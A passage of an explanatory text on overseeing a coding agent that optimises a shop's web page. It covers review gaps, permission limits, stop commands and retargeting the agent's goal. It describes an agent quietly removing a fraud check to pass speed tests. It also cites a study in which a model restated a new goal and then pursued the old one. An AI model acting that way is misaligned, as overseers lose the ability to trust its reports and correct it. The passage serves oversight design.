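| The engineer approves a change without reading it | Nothing inside the pair | A second reviewer, or a trial release to a few customers |

This design is weakest in the last two rows. The agent can correct many errors, but only those that something reports to it, and a skipped fraud check makes the page faster without breaking any test. The engineer can make such a change easier to notice by having the agent list every check it removed and by keeping each batch of changes small enough to read. Errors that neither partner would notice require a wider system. A trial release adds customers and a monitoring program, so that a rise in fraudulent orders can trigger a reversal of the change.

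Each kind of limit applies here. The agent can edit its own copy freely, because the engineer can throw the copy away. It should ask before changing how the shop takes payments, and wait if nobody answers. A stop command should leave the last working version intact. If the engineer isn't sure what is slowing the page down, it may be enough to ask a system that only analyses the code, instead of giving an agent the job.

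Suppose that on Wednesday the engineer learns that blind customers can't use the page, and decides that fixing this matters more than speed. A coding agent is in principle highly retargetable, since one new sentence can redirect it, but the old goal is still present in several places. The tests still measure loading time, the agent's notes contain a plan for reducing it, other copies of the agent may be working from those notes, and the session record is full of changes made for speed. Such a record could keep the agent on its old task, as it did with the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

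The engineer should therefore change the goal everywhere it appears, by stopping the other copies, rewriting the plan, and adding tests with the screen-reading software that blind customers use. Speed can remain as a limit. For instance, the page must not become slower than it was on Monday. Having the agent restate the new goal is a useful check but not enough, since one of those models restated its goal correctly and then did something else.

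A better check is a choice where the two goals would lead to different actions. The page has hidden text labels that screen-reading software speaks aloud, and removing them would save a tenth of a second. The engineer can ask the agent to propose its next five changes without making them. If it proposes removing the labels, it is still working toward Monday's goal.
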